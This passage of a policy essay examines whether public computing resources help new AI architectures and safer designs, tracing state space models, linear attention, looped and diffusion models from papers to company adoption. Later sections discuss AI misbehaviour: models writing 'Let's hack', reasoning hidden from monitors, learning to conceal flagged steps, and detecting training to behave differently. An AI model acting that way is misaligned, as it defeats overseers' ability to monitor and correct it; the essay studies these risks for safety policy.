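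The claim is hard to disprove because any laboratory that produced a new architecture must have let someone work on it. It also leaves out the many designs that researchers with that freedom produced and nobody used. It is more informative to follow particular designs from the first paper to a company's models and see who paid at each stage.

### Attention and the transformer

Early neural translation systems compressed a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and generated the translation from that list, so long sentences lost detail. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added attention, a mechanism that let the system look back at every word of the original and weight each one before producing the next word of the translation. Attention raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from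 17.8 to 26.8 on an English-to-French test.

The three researchers worked at universities in Montréal and Bremen. They acknowledged research funding and computing support from several Canadian agencies, including Calcul Québec and Compute Canada, which ran shared machines for academics. Public compute therefore probably helped them develop the attention mechanism, though they didn't distinguish machine time from grants in the acknowledgement.

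Attention was a university idea. In 2017 researchers at Google built the transformer, the central architecture of modern AI, by keeping attention and dropping the recurrent network around it. Their main experiments needed only one machine with eight chips, which many universities could have afforded, so a shortage of academic compute doesn't explain why the redesign came from a company.

### State space models

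A state space model keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, called the state, and updates it as each token arrives:

xₖ = Āxₖ₋₁ + B̄uₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ

Here uₖ is the input at step k, xₖ is the state and yₖ is the output. The matrix Ā sets how the old state carries over, B̄ sets how the new input enters, and C turns the state into an output. To generate text, the model needs only the current state, however much text came before.

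Updating the state one token at a time would make training slow. But if the matrices are the same at every step, each output is also a fixed weighted sum of all the inputs so far: yₖ = CB̄uₖ + CĀB̄uₖ₋₁ + CĀ²B̄uₖ₋₂, and so on. Chips can calculate such sums for a whole passage at once, but multiplying Ā by itself thousands of times to get the weights takes a lot of computation. In *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, Gu, Goel and Ré (2021) found a way to write the matrix that avoids most of this work. Their design, S4, ran up to 30 times as fast as its predecessor and used up to 400 times less memory.

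At 249 million parameters, S4 predicted text almost as well as a transformer of similar size and generated it about 60 times as fast. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was 20.95 against the transformer's 20.51 (lower is better). S4 was largely public research, done at Stanford with grants from US government agencies including NSF and the National Institutes of Health. Google supplied at least part of the computing time, through cloud credits that the university's institute for human-centred AI distributed.

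S4 treats every token the same way, so it can't learn to store an important word and skip a trivial one. Albert Gu and Tri Dao, then at Carnegie Mellon University and Princeton respectively, addressed this in *Mamba* (2023) by making B̄, C and the size of each update depend on the token. In tests at about 360 million parameters, the change cut perplexity from 10.93 to 8.71. It also meant that the output could no longer be computed as a fixed weighted sum, so they wrote new GPU code that ran the step-by-step calculation 20 to 40 times as fast as a standard implementation.

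Mamba could generate text four to five times as fast as a similar transformer because it didn't have to store a growing record of earlier tokens. Gu and Dao acknowledged that they had tested only fairly small models, of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and that others had yet to test larger ones. They name no compute provider in the paper's acknowledgements. They also trained Mamba on the human genome, with sequences of up to a million units. A public programme restricted to science, like the UK's 2026 open call, could have supported that part of the work.

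Nvidia ran the larger test about six months later. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe et al., 2024) compared a transformer, pure state space models and a hybrid, each with about 8 billion parameters. The hybrid combined Mamba-2, a revised version of Mamba, with a few attention layers. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, it scored 2.65 points higher than the transformer on average across 12 language tasks.

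At the reported speed on 1,024 H100s, training the hybrid would take a little over six days, or about 158,000 H100-hours. At $2 per H100-hour, that would cost about $315,000, and training the matching transformer would cost a similar amount. A UK AI for Science award could have covered both training runs.

Nvidia has used hybrids in its own models ever since. In *Nemotron-H* (2025), a family of models with 8 billion to 56 billion parameters, attention makes up only about 8% of the layers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) added mixture-of-experts layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extended the design to 550 billion parameters, with 55 billion active for each token. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) still uses that design. IBM adopted a similar hybrid design for its Granite 4.0 models.

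The Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded research center in Abu Dhabi, also trained large models of this kind after Nvidia's first test. Its Falcon Mamba (2024) had 7 billion parameters, and its hybrid Falcon-H1 (2025) had up to 34 billion.

Nvidia's stated reason is efficiency in generating text. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that attention must store and consult a record that grows with every token, while a Mamba-2 layer stores a state of constant size. The company kept some attention because it gives the model direct access to any earlier token. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) examines why Mamba models without attention, including one from Nvidia and one from the French company Mistral, have trouble retrieving a number from a long phone book.

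Nvidia sells chips and gives these models away, so its choice of design is weaker evidence of savings than the same choice by a company that runs models for many paying customers. Some Chinese developers that run such services have adopted a closely related design.

### Linear attention

Standard attention stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key that helps later tokens find it and a value that holds its content. Linear attention instead adds each key and value to a single matrix of fixed size. In *Transformers are RNNs* (2020), Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues showed that this turns a transformer into a kind of recurrent network. Swiss public research grants supported the work, and the acknowledgements list no compute provider.

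Simply adding pairs together blurs them. DeltaNet, a later version, reduces the problem by checking what the matrix already returns for a key and storing only the correction. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a way to forget:

W_new = αW_old + β(v − αW_old k)kᵀ

W is the matrix, k is the new key and v is the new value. The number α sets how much of the old memory to keep, and β sets how strongly to write the correction. Yang was at MIT and the other two were at Nvidia, so this design, Gated DeltaNet, began partly inside a company. In their acknowledgements, they thank individual colleagues and mention no public machine.

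The memory savings can be large. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a version of Gated DeltaNet in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 that uses 128-by-128 matrices, each holding 16,384 numbers. An ordinary attention unit of the same width, with its own keys and values, would store 256 numbers for every token, so at 128,000 tokens it would hold 2,000 times as much as one matrix. The difference is smaller in practice because developers share and compress keys and values.

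Alibaba uses full attention in one layer out of four and Gated DeltaNet in the other three. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that this hybrid beat a full-attention transformer on eight of nine selected benchmarks and a hybrid with sliding-window attention on seven. Alibaba's researchers caution that these results don't show which component caused each improvement. The company also added a small gate to the full-attention layers. In an example in *What Broke & Why*, the first token received 46.7% of the attention whatever the text was about, and the gate reduced this to 4.8%.

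Moonshot, another Chinese developer, refined Gated DeltaNet's memory. The original uses one number, α, to control forgetting for the whole memory matrix. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, uses a separate number for each feature of the key, so the model can keep some kinds of information while discarding others. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the equations.

Researchers brought both the idea and their code to Moonshot. Songlin Yang and Yu Zhang worked on DeltaNet together and released a software library for running linear attention quickly on GPUs. Both also co-wrote Moonshot's paper on the new design, according to the bibliography of *FlyWheel* (2026). A fast implementation may have helped adoption as much as the benchmark results did, because it lets a company try such a layer without first writing low-level chip code.

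Researchers used public supercomputers to work on the design after companies had adopted it. In *Complex KDA* (2026), academics extended Moonshot's version using five EuroHPC machines, including JUPITER in Germany and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. They may well improve it, but here public compute helped researchers refine a company's architecture rather than persuade a company to try a new one.

### Looped models

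*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) traces the looped design behind Huginn, the Maryland model, to the Universal Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2018. The Universal Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly and keeps a running halting score for each token. When the score passes a threshold, the model stops working on that token, so difficult tokens can receive more computation than easy ones.

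Small experiments suggested that repeating a few layers could replace some of the layers in a normal model. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), researchers trained a block of four layers and looped it up to 12 times. Each doubling of total depth added about the same number of points to accuracy. On basic reasoning tasks, extra depth from loops helped 1.19 times as much as extra depth from new layers, although the looped model had far fewer parameters.

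ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, then joined several universities to train Ouro, a family of looped models. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as much text as was used to train Huginn. Rui-Jie Zhu of the University of California, Santa Cruz, led both this work and the survey, which describes Huginn's structure in detail. The Ouro team therefore knew of the publicly funded model, but ByteDance might have pursued looping without it.

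Looped models remain mostly at the research stage. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that they don't improve reliably when users run more loops, and that the problem is especially severe in Ouro. Their commercial appeal is also less clear than that of hybrids, because looping saves parameter memory but each repetition requires extra computation and usually extra working memory.

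### Diffusion language models

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA, a language model that researchers at Renmin University in Beijing developed with the Chinese technology company Ant Group. During training, the software hides a random share of the tokens, and the model learns to fill them in using the text on both sides. To write an answer, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. LLaDA is still a transformer, so it differs from standard language models mainly in how it is trained and the order in which it writes.

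*Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, achieved accuracy comparable to Meta's LLaMA-3 8B across 15 standard tasks. LLaDA also did better than GPT-4 at completing poems in reverse order, which is awkward for models that learn to write only from left to right. But the team used its compute to train the largest LLaDA it could, so it couldn't train a conventional model at the same scale for comparison.

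Ten months later, *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reported a diffusion model with 100 billion parameters. Most of the researchers work at Ant Group, and two are from Renmin University.

Diffusion models attract companies because they can be fast, settling several tokens in one round. But each round may reprocess the whole passage, and the usual way of storing earlier computation doesn't suit a model that can still change its text. So companies have run large tests of diffusion models, but these models aren't yet as widely adopted as hybrids are among open models.

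### Who paid for the tests

The table brings these histories together. "None named" means that the acknowledgements credit no provider of machine time.

| Design | Place of origin | Who provided compute for the early work | Large test outside a company | Early large company test | Reason for company interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Montréal and Bremen | Canadian public agencies, at least in part | A translation system | Google's transformer, 2017 | Better translation, faster training |
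| State space models | Stanford, then Carnegie Mellon and Princeton | Google Cloud credits for S4; none named for Mamba | Falcon-H1, 34 billion parameters, after Nvidia's first test | Nvidia, 8 billion, 2024 | Less memory, faster generation |
| Linear attention | Switzerland, then MIT with Nvidia | None named | Ai2's hybrid, 7 billion, after companies had adopted the design | Alibaba and Moonshot, 2025 | Less memory on long texts |
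| Looped models | Google, then Maryland and others | US Department of Energy for Huginn | Huginn, 3.5 billion | ByteDance's Ouro, 2.6 billion, 2025 | More reasoning from fewer parameters |
| Diffusion language models | Renmin University with Ant Group | Uncertain | None clearly separate from a company; LLaDA had 8 billion | Ant Group, 100 billion, 2025 | Several tokens at a time |

Public compute may have contributed more than the table suggests, because researchers sometimes forget to credit a computing centre in their acknowledgements, and public grants help pay for many university clusters. Still, state space models and linear attention, the two families that have spread furthest through recent open models, reached their first large company tests without any visible large public allocation. Looping, the design with the largest visible public allocation, is still at the research stage.

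OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish full descriptions of their leading closed models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use any of these designs. The evidence for adoption comes almost entirely from companies that release their models.

Most of the adoption was also partial. Nvidia and Alibaba replaced many attention layers but kept the same chips, next-token training and much of the same software. That was far easier than moving to a different kind of system. Zador and colleagues want networks that process sparse signals on brain-like chips, and they say GPUs are poorly suited to this. The success of these hybrids is weak evidence that companies would adopt anything so different.

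### What public compute could have changed

Nvidia's test cost a few hundred thousand dollars, a trivial sum for a large developer, and a design that uses less memory in every customer's conversation can quickly recover that cost. A public programme that paid for the same test could have brought the result forward by at most about six months, the time between the Mamba paper and Nvidia's study. For LLaDA, the equivalent gap was ten months.

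These short delays come from designs that companies picked up. A good design that no company tested would leave no record of a delay, so the histories can't show how many good designs stalled for lack of a larger training run. Public compute could help such designs, especially if their early results were mixed or their inventors had no contacts in industry.

Companies adopt outside architectures for commercial reasons, which also fits the expectation that they will most neglect designs whose main advantage is safety. A public programme that judges proposals mainly on efficiency will tend to select designs that companies would soon test anyway. It is likely to add more by backing designs whose main benefit companies can't sell.

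### Have companies already tried the alternatives?

Companies may have privately tested and rejected many of the ideas that academics would want to scale up. In *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball treats it as common knowledge in the industry that the top laboratories have tried most ideas academics work on, often at larger scale. If he is right, a public programme could spend much of its money repeating failed experiments.

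Ball's evidence is thin. He quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose friend at a leading laboratory complained that nothing worth reading was being published any more. That supports the view that laboratories keep results secret, but it doesn't show which designs they have tested. Despite the problem, Ball wants more public research into alignment, user control and how models work, and he supports taking NAIRR beyond its pilot, at an estimated cost of $2.6 billion over six years.

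Looping fits his account fairly well. Google had a looped model, the Universal Transformer, seven years before Huginn, and Tay and colleagues included it in their 2022 comparison of ten architectures. Leading companies have more than enough computing power to try most published ideas. But Google published both results, so they are weak evidence about its unpublished experiments.

By late 2025, MiniMax had tried linear attention and gone back to full attention, while Alibaba and Moonshot were adopting newer forms of linear attention. These companies had similar skills and incentives but reached different conclusions, so one laboratory's private rejection of an architecture would not have settled whether the others should use it.

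Outsiders can't check a company's unpublished negative result. They can't see how large the model was, whether engineers tuned it as carefully as the transformer, or whether the problem lay in the architecture or the code. They know why MiniMax's sliding-window test was a poor guide only because the company explained it.

Negative results also go out of date. BigScience's decision against state space models for BLOOM was reasonable in 2022. Mamba appeared the following year, and by 2026 Nvidia had a Mamba hybrid with three times as many parameters as BLOOM. A company that had quietly rejected state space models in 2022 would have had a sound result, but by 2024 it would have been a poor guide to what to build.

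Companies may never have considered alignability in these private decisions. Their published reasons for choosing hybrids concern accuracy, memory and speed. Engineers who drop a design because it runs slowly have no reason to give it the later training needed to find out how well it follows instructions or how easily people can inspect its reasoning. Companies could therefore have "already tried" a design without learning how safe it is.

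A company might also have run the safety test, found an advantage and still decided that the design was too expensive. Outsiders would never learn the result. A public test would repeat the company's work, but it would give other developers and regulators a result they could examine. Funders could limit the duplication by asking companies in confidence which designs they have tested and why they stopped.

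## Does public compute reach designs meant to be safer?

Some public compute reaches designs meant to be safer, mostly where a funder has set out to support safety. General programmes let applicants choose their own questions within broad subject limits, and people who propose new architectures usually want better performance or lower costs. Their designs may be easier to align, harder to align or no different. Maryland's award, the largest visible public award for alternative architectures, helped produce Huginn, whose design safety researchers soon cited as a possible threat to oversight.

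### Reasoning that overseers can't read

Many current models work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have a second model read those steps and flag signs of misbehaviour. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere describe this as a rare opportunity for AI safety that developers could easily lose.

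They give two reasons why written reasoning is informative. First, models often write down what they are doing even when they don't have to, and some that misbehaved in tests wrote phrases such as "Let's hack". Second, a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it back. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, even if the model loses the habit of thinking aloud.

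That protection depends on the architecture. Huginn loops the output of its last core layer back into its first core layer without producing any text, and Korbak and colleagues cite it among designs that might not need to write out any of their reasoning. At its usual setting, equivalent to 132 layers, Huginn can run only a few more steps without writing text than Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 126 layers. But users can increase the number of loops, while a standard transformer's depth is fixed after training. Huginn is too weak to be dangerous, so the worry is about a frontier model with the same kind of loop.

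Staying with the transformer doesn't guarantee readable reasoning either. Training that rewards only correct answers may make the written steps drift away from ordinary English, and developers who penalise bad-looking steps may teach a model to hide them. A model could also write harmless reasoning while doing something else internally. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers weigh the loss of oversight before going ahead with a new architecture, and explain the decision publicly if they deploy the model. They don't propose a ban on hidden reasoning. UKRI did not ask applicants for a similar assessment or explanation in the criteria for its 2026 open call.

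The NAIRR pilot, a public programme, has also supported a partial remedy. In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) at the University of Illinois trained models to translate their own hidden reasoning into words. Through the pilot, they used the Frontera supercomputer, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's models. They also used other public machines and had funding from several agencies and companies.

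Their models reason by feeding the final internal state back in as the next input, where a normal model would write a word. After a set number of these hidden steps, the model answers. Training scores it on whether the answer is right and on how well it can write out the reasoning from the hidden states alone. The team withholds the question for the second part so that the explanation has to come from those states.

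On GSM8K, a school maths test, a model with a billion parameters scored 42.5% when it reasoned in six hidden steps. The same model scored 64.1% when trained to write out its reasoning, which took more than 150 tokens per question, but only 10.3% when the written reasoning was limited to six tokens. In a separate test, a model that handles images was trained to explain itself as a safety feature, and this raised its average accuracy from 61.5% to 63.7%.

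It is much less clear that the explanations are true. Zhao and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, rate how well each explanation agreed with the final answer, from 0 to 1. Their best version averaged 0.53 when the answer was right and 0.24 when it was wrong. They take this gap as a sign that the explanations reflect real reasoning. But an overseer most needs a reliable explanation when something has gone wrong, which is when agreement was weakest.

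An explanation can also match an answer without describing how the model reached it. The model learned to write explanations that resemble the worked solutions in its training data, and it might do this while calculating the answer some other way. A stronger test would alter the hidden states and check whether the explanation and the answer changed together. The team would also need to test models that have an incentive to mislead, since maths problems don't create one.

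### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the most ambitious attempt to build a different kind of AI for the sake of safety. Yoshua Bengio, one of the three inventors of the attention mechanism, founded the Montréal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it. LawZero divides agency into intelligence, the means to act on the world, and the pursuit of goals. It aims to build a system with a lot of intelligence and very little of the other two.

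The design has two main parts, a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that evaluates them. LawZero hopes this will allow creative thinking without letting the generator determine what the system treats as true.

LawZero also wants to rewrite the training data to separate facts from people's statements about them, a step it calls contextualization. If a builder writes that a bridge is safe, the rewritten data would record that the builder made this claim and leave open whether it is true. Ordinary language models learn to continue text regardless of who wrote it or why. A model trained on the rewritten data should be better at reporting what is likely to be true, rather than what someone in a given position would say.

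LawZero's other main requirement is consequence invariance, which means that training gives the system no feedback about what its outputs cause. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail could start a run that makes the bank fail. If training rewarded the system for accurate forecasts like this one, it could learn to shape events to fit its forecasts. LawZero wants to remove that incentive, whereas much current training rewards a model for the results it achieves.

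These are mostly changes to the data and the training objective, not to the layers of the network. LawZero's overview doesn't call for unusual hardware, so a national GPU supercomputer should suit the work. Scientist AI would even fall within the current paradigm as Shah and colleagues broadly define it, because it still learns from large amounts of data.

LawZero's research page lists theoretical work and one experiment, but no results from a trained Scientist AI. The experiment tested existing models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so it is not evidence that Scientist AI works. Researchers disturbed a model's internal signals at one sentence, either by switching some off or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples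 to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers sometimes switch signals off during training and add noise during use, so a model might be able to work out whether it is being trained and behave differently.

Officials have made stronger claims about LawZero's system than its researchers have. In LawZero's funding announcement, Germany's digital minister says the system "works purely on the basis of facts" and has no goals of its own. LawZero's researchers describe this as an ideal to aim for.

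Even a successful Scientist AI could be misused. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a goal and carry out each answer, making a system without goals part of an agent. LawZero's limits on the system's ability to act would then depend on whoever was running it. The system might also need to be about as capable as the agents it supervises to catch their subtler tricks, and training it to that level could be very expensive.

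Scientist AI's intended use as a guardrail makes it easier to adopt. A company could use it to check the actions its own model proposes, without replacing that model or rebuilding its training methods around an unfamiliar design. The company would still have to pay for the checks and accept some delay.

### Who pays for LawZero's computing

LawZero began with a reported US$30 million in private donations, according to *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026). After a Gates Foundation grant in August 2025, LawZero said it had raised over US$35 million in total (LawZero, 2025).

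In February 2026, Canada's AI minister announced a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, which couldn't yet say how much it was seeking. The same month, a joint declaration by Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In September, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from the two governments. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports C$150 million from Canada and €100 million, or over C$160 million, from Germany. Together, these slightly exceed the announced total, perhaps because of exchange rates.

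| Date | Support for LawZero | Amount | Public compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Donations, including a Gates Foundation grant | over US$35 million | No |
| February 2026 | Letter of intent from Ottawa | not disclosed | Not yet |
| July 2026 | Computing resources from Nvidia | not disclosed | No, a company gave them directly |
| September 2026 | Commitment from Canada and Germany | up to C$300 million | The part spent on computing |

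In July, LawZero (2026) said Nvidia's donation would help it train and evaluate the core components of Scientist AI at scale. The September money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a dedicated computing facility in Canada, which LawZero will set up with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C. LawZero has not said how much will go to the facility. A tenth of C$300 million, about US$21 million, would buy nearly 11 million H100-hours at $2 each, close to 60 times what Ai2 used for its 7-billion-parameter hybrid. LawZero could therefore afford proper comparisons with conventional models and still spend most of the money on staff.

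This would be public compute in that governments pay for it, but it works very differently from NAIRR or AIRR. Canada and Germany chose one organisation with a famous founder and a particular design. Researchers with a rival idea for safer AI can't apply for time on LawZero's machine unless LawZero decides to share it. But LawZero can plan a long series of experiments without waiting for the next call for proposals, and it can hire the engineers to run them.

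The arrangement also makes LawZero dependent on two governments. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from market and government pressure. The new commitment is about six times the total it had announced raising by August 2025. Both governments say the project contributes to technological sovereignty, and they may want visible products sooner than careful research can produce them.

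### The Alignment Project

Researchers without Bengio's reputation have had a more open route to funding and computing through the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund launched in July 2025 with £15 million, plus £5 million in free cloud computing from Amazon (Tech.eu, *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI*). It grew as more funders joined. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million that averaged about £450,000.

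Amazon's credits count as public compute, since a government programme arranges them for researchers. At $2 per H100-hour, £5 million would buy about 3.3 million hours, or perhaps half that at a cloud company's list prices. Split equally among 60 projects, that is about 54,000 hours each at the lower price. This could be enough to train one 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, but not quite enough for the matched pair needed to compare two architectures. But many alignment projects are theoretical or use models that are already trained, so the fund could give more compute to the few that need it. If ten projects shared all the credits, each could train a model on the scale of Ai2's hybrid.

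The fund provides compute and also pays salaries, an important cost that AIRR's terms don't cover. Shortlisted applicants also spent four weeks improving their proposals with an expert. But the fund normally pays grants monthly in arrears, once a team has met its milestones. A small non-profit might struggle to cover the cost of a large training run in the meantime, a problem that credits avoid.

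According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, reviewers judged whether a proposal was relevant to alignment, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. A new architecture could do well on relevance and innovation but would have more trouble with actionability. Reviewers considered how the research fitted the needs of industry or regulators, and companies might not want the design for years. Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria, and the funders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. That gives developers of current systems some influence over which alternatives get support, though they may know best which problems are worth solving.

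The institute's overview doesn't separate projects that change a model's architecture or training from those that study existing models. The £27 million total therefore covers alignment in general, and the share that went to new designs may be small. A reader could find out by classifying the individual project descriptions.

Canada joined the fund in 2025, and the Government of Canada (2025) stressed that it would allow experiments beyond normal academic reach. Applications have closed, and the institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A team that got promising results from the first round therefore has no assured way to pay for the next, larger test.

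### Language models built to be inspected

Some researchers have tried to make language models easier to understand from the start. One method is the concept bottleneck, a layer that represents named ideas, such as a medical symptom or the tone of a sentence, which the model has to use to produce its output. An overseer can then see which concepts influenced an answer and turn some of them down. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), researchers at the University of California, San Diego, added such a layer to models that others had already trained.

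In 2026, the American start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a full-sized language model built on this idea. It has 8 billion parameters, and the company trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens. The model routes information through about 33,000 concepts that the developers defined and about 100,000 that it learned in training. A further channel carries whatever the concepts don't capture, which could include exactly the information an overseer wants to see.

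Guide Labs says the model performs comparably to models trained on two to seven times as much data. This is the company's own comparison, but if it holds up, making the model interpretable sacrificed fairly little performance. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6.5e22 FLOP, or 46,000 H100-hours. The UK's Innovator route offered up to three times that much compute, but Guide Labs relied on venture capital.

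Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary transformers of equal ability, according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI. The researchers forced nearly all of a network's connections to zero during training, so that each part of the network interacted with only a few others. The set of connections responsible for a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary transformer with the same accuracy at predicting text, and people could work out what the connections did. But the researchers had trouble keeping the sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of active parameters.

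No company would sell a model with that penalty, so this work is a natural candidate for public compute. A sparse equivalent of an 86-hour test run with a billion parameters would take 8,600 to 86,000 H100-hours. A Gateway award might cover the low end of that range and an Innovator award the high end. OpenAI paid for the early research, which is some evidence against the claim that companies neglect designs whose main advantage is safety. Companies may be willing to explore such designs on a small scale but have little reason to pay for the larger tests.

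### Can funders rank designs by alignability?

To favour safer designs, a programme would need a way to identify them. Reviewers at the Alignment Project judged the relevance of proposals and the strength of their arguments, which is probably all they could do before anyone had trained the models. Ranking models after training is more realistic, but even then researchers have no agreed measure of safety.

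Researchers have made the most progress on written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that take little compute: legibility, or whether a reader can follow the steps, and coverage, or whether the steps contain what is needed to reach the answer. Any capable language model can score both. They are only proxies for monitorability, since a perfectly legible account can still leave out a harmful motive. The paper treats efficient measurement of monitorability itself as an open problem.

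Korbak and colleagues suggest several other tests. Researchers could measure how much a model can work out without writing anything, or change its written steps and see whether the answer changes. They could also give the model chances to misbehave in a simulated task and count how often a monitor catches it. This last test is closest to what an overseer wants to know, and it is affordable. If a monitor caught 80% of a transformer's bad actions and 85% of a new design's, researchers would need about 900 bad actions from each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Running a finished model 900 times costs little compared with training it.

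A larger difficulty is that comparing one model of each architecture gives little evidence about the architectures themselves. A different random start or a slightly different mix of data might change how either model behaves, so researchers would have to train several models of each. They would also have to compare the architectures at equal ability as well as equal training compute. A weak model may look safe because it can't plan anything harmful or conceal what it does, and its advantage could vanish once it was as capable as the other.

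Different designs are also meant to be safe in different ways. Measures of written reasoning are useful for a transformer that writes out its reasoning, but they reveal little about Scientist AI, whose main safety feature is supposed to be that it has no goals. The number of connections a model uses for a task is informative for a sparse transformer but nearly meaningless for a model with a concept layer. To combine such measures into one score, someone would have to decide how much a readable chain of thought is worth relative to an absence of goals, which no experiment can settle.

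Designers may also tune their models to whatever test a funder chooses. Zhao and colleagues trained their models to reproduce written solutions, then used similarity to written solutions as one measure of how good the models' explanations were. That was a reasonable check that training had worked, but a funder couldn't treat it as independent evidence of honesty. Someone other than the designers would have to choose the final tests and keep at least some of them secret until training ends.

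Funders don't need a precise ranking. They could ask each applicant to state what safety advantage the design should have and what result would show that it doesn't have one. A proposal for a design with hidden reasoning would then need at least a plan for oversight. This requirement would filter out designs whose inventors had not thought about safety, but it would be a poor way to choose between two serious proposals.

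### The case for studying existing models

Many people concerned about safety would spend the compute on studying the models companies already deploy. Those models pose the risks that exist now, and findings about them can be useful immediately. A safer design helps only if someone adopts it, and companies may have moved on to something else by the time it is ready. Shah and colleagues warn that a change of paradigm would make many of their safety plans inappropriate, which is another reason not to encourage one.

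Work on Isambard-AI offers some evidence for this view. According to the University of Bristol, which runs the machine and has an interest in reporting successes, OpenAI has since used Geodesic Research's synthetic text about AI in its own experiments. A company can add such text to its training data without changing its chips, software or model design, so this is a much more direct route to influence than any new architecture has had.

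The argument is weaker where companies would do the work anyway. A developer has strong commercial reasons to stop its own models from embarrassing it. Public compute adds most where companies would rather not investigate, or would keep the results to themselves. Anthropic took part in the Isambard-AI study of planted vulnerabilities, which suggests that companies will sometimes cooperate on such questions. But if current methods have a flaw that better data and monitoring can't fix, research confined to current models will at best reveal it, and someone will need to have an alternative ready.

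Hybrids of attention and recurrence fall between the two positions, because several companies already release them and Merrill and colleagues left their effects on safety for future work. Ai2 has a hybrid and a transformer, each with 7 billion parameters, that were trained in broadly similar ways. Researchers could give both the same safety training, though they would have to adapt the examples to each design, and then compare how the models behave and how well monitors can follow their reasoning. Training on 10 billion tokens would take about 300 H100-hours per model, so one Gateway award could cover many repetitions.

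## Is compute what academic researchers lack?

More compute will change little if researchers mainly lack something else. In a 2022 survey, about half of American AI researchers said they would spend extra money on people first, and only a fifth said compute. But those who already used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough, and anyone testing a new architecture at a convincing scale would be in that small group of heavy users.

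### What researchers said held them back

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, ran the survey and published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. A conference paper, *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), describes the methods more fully. CSET collected email addresses for about 27,000 US-based authors from 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and for about 3,900 people in technical AI jobs at companies. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, and two-thirds of those who finished worked in academia. If everyone on the lists got an invitation, fewer than 2% replied.

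Respondents considered the project they thought had contributed most to their field in the previous five years. Ninety per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, while only 52% said the same of large amounts of compute and 51% of unique data. They also said they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute.

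Still, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they didn't have enough compute, though 43% had never rejected one for that reason. When asked what the government could usefully provide, 325 people chose grants, 268 compute and 148 technical staff. Grants may have come first partly because researchers can spend them on the other options.

These answers are now old, because CSET sent most of the invitations in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and language models have since become the focus of much of the field. Even then, academics were more likely than industry researchers to say their need for compute was growing faster than their access to it.

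The survey also provides little evidence about the researchers who matter most here, those who use the most compute. Worry about future compute rose with current use and was highest among the academics who used the most. Training one model the size of Ai2's hybrid takes about 186,000 H100-hours, which would fall in the survey's second-highest band, 50,001 to 500,000 GPU-hours. So few respondents were in that band that Gelles and colleagues merged it with the one above.

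Researchers also adapt to the compute they have, and a survey about obstacles can miss this, because someone who has never considered training a new architecture won't report having abandoned one. One respondent wrote that they deliberately chose projects that a lack of compute wouldn't block, and saw several lifetimes of work in those areas.

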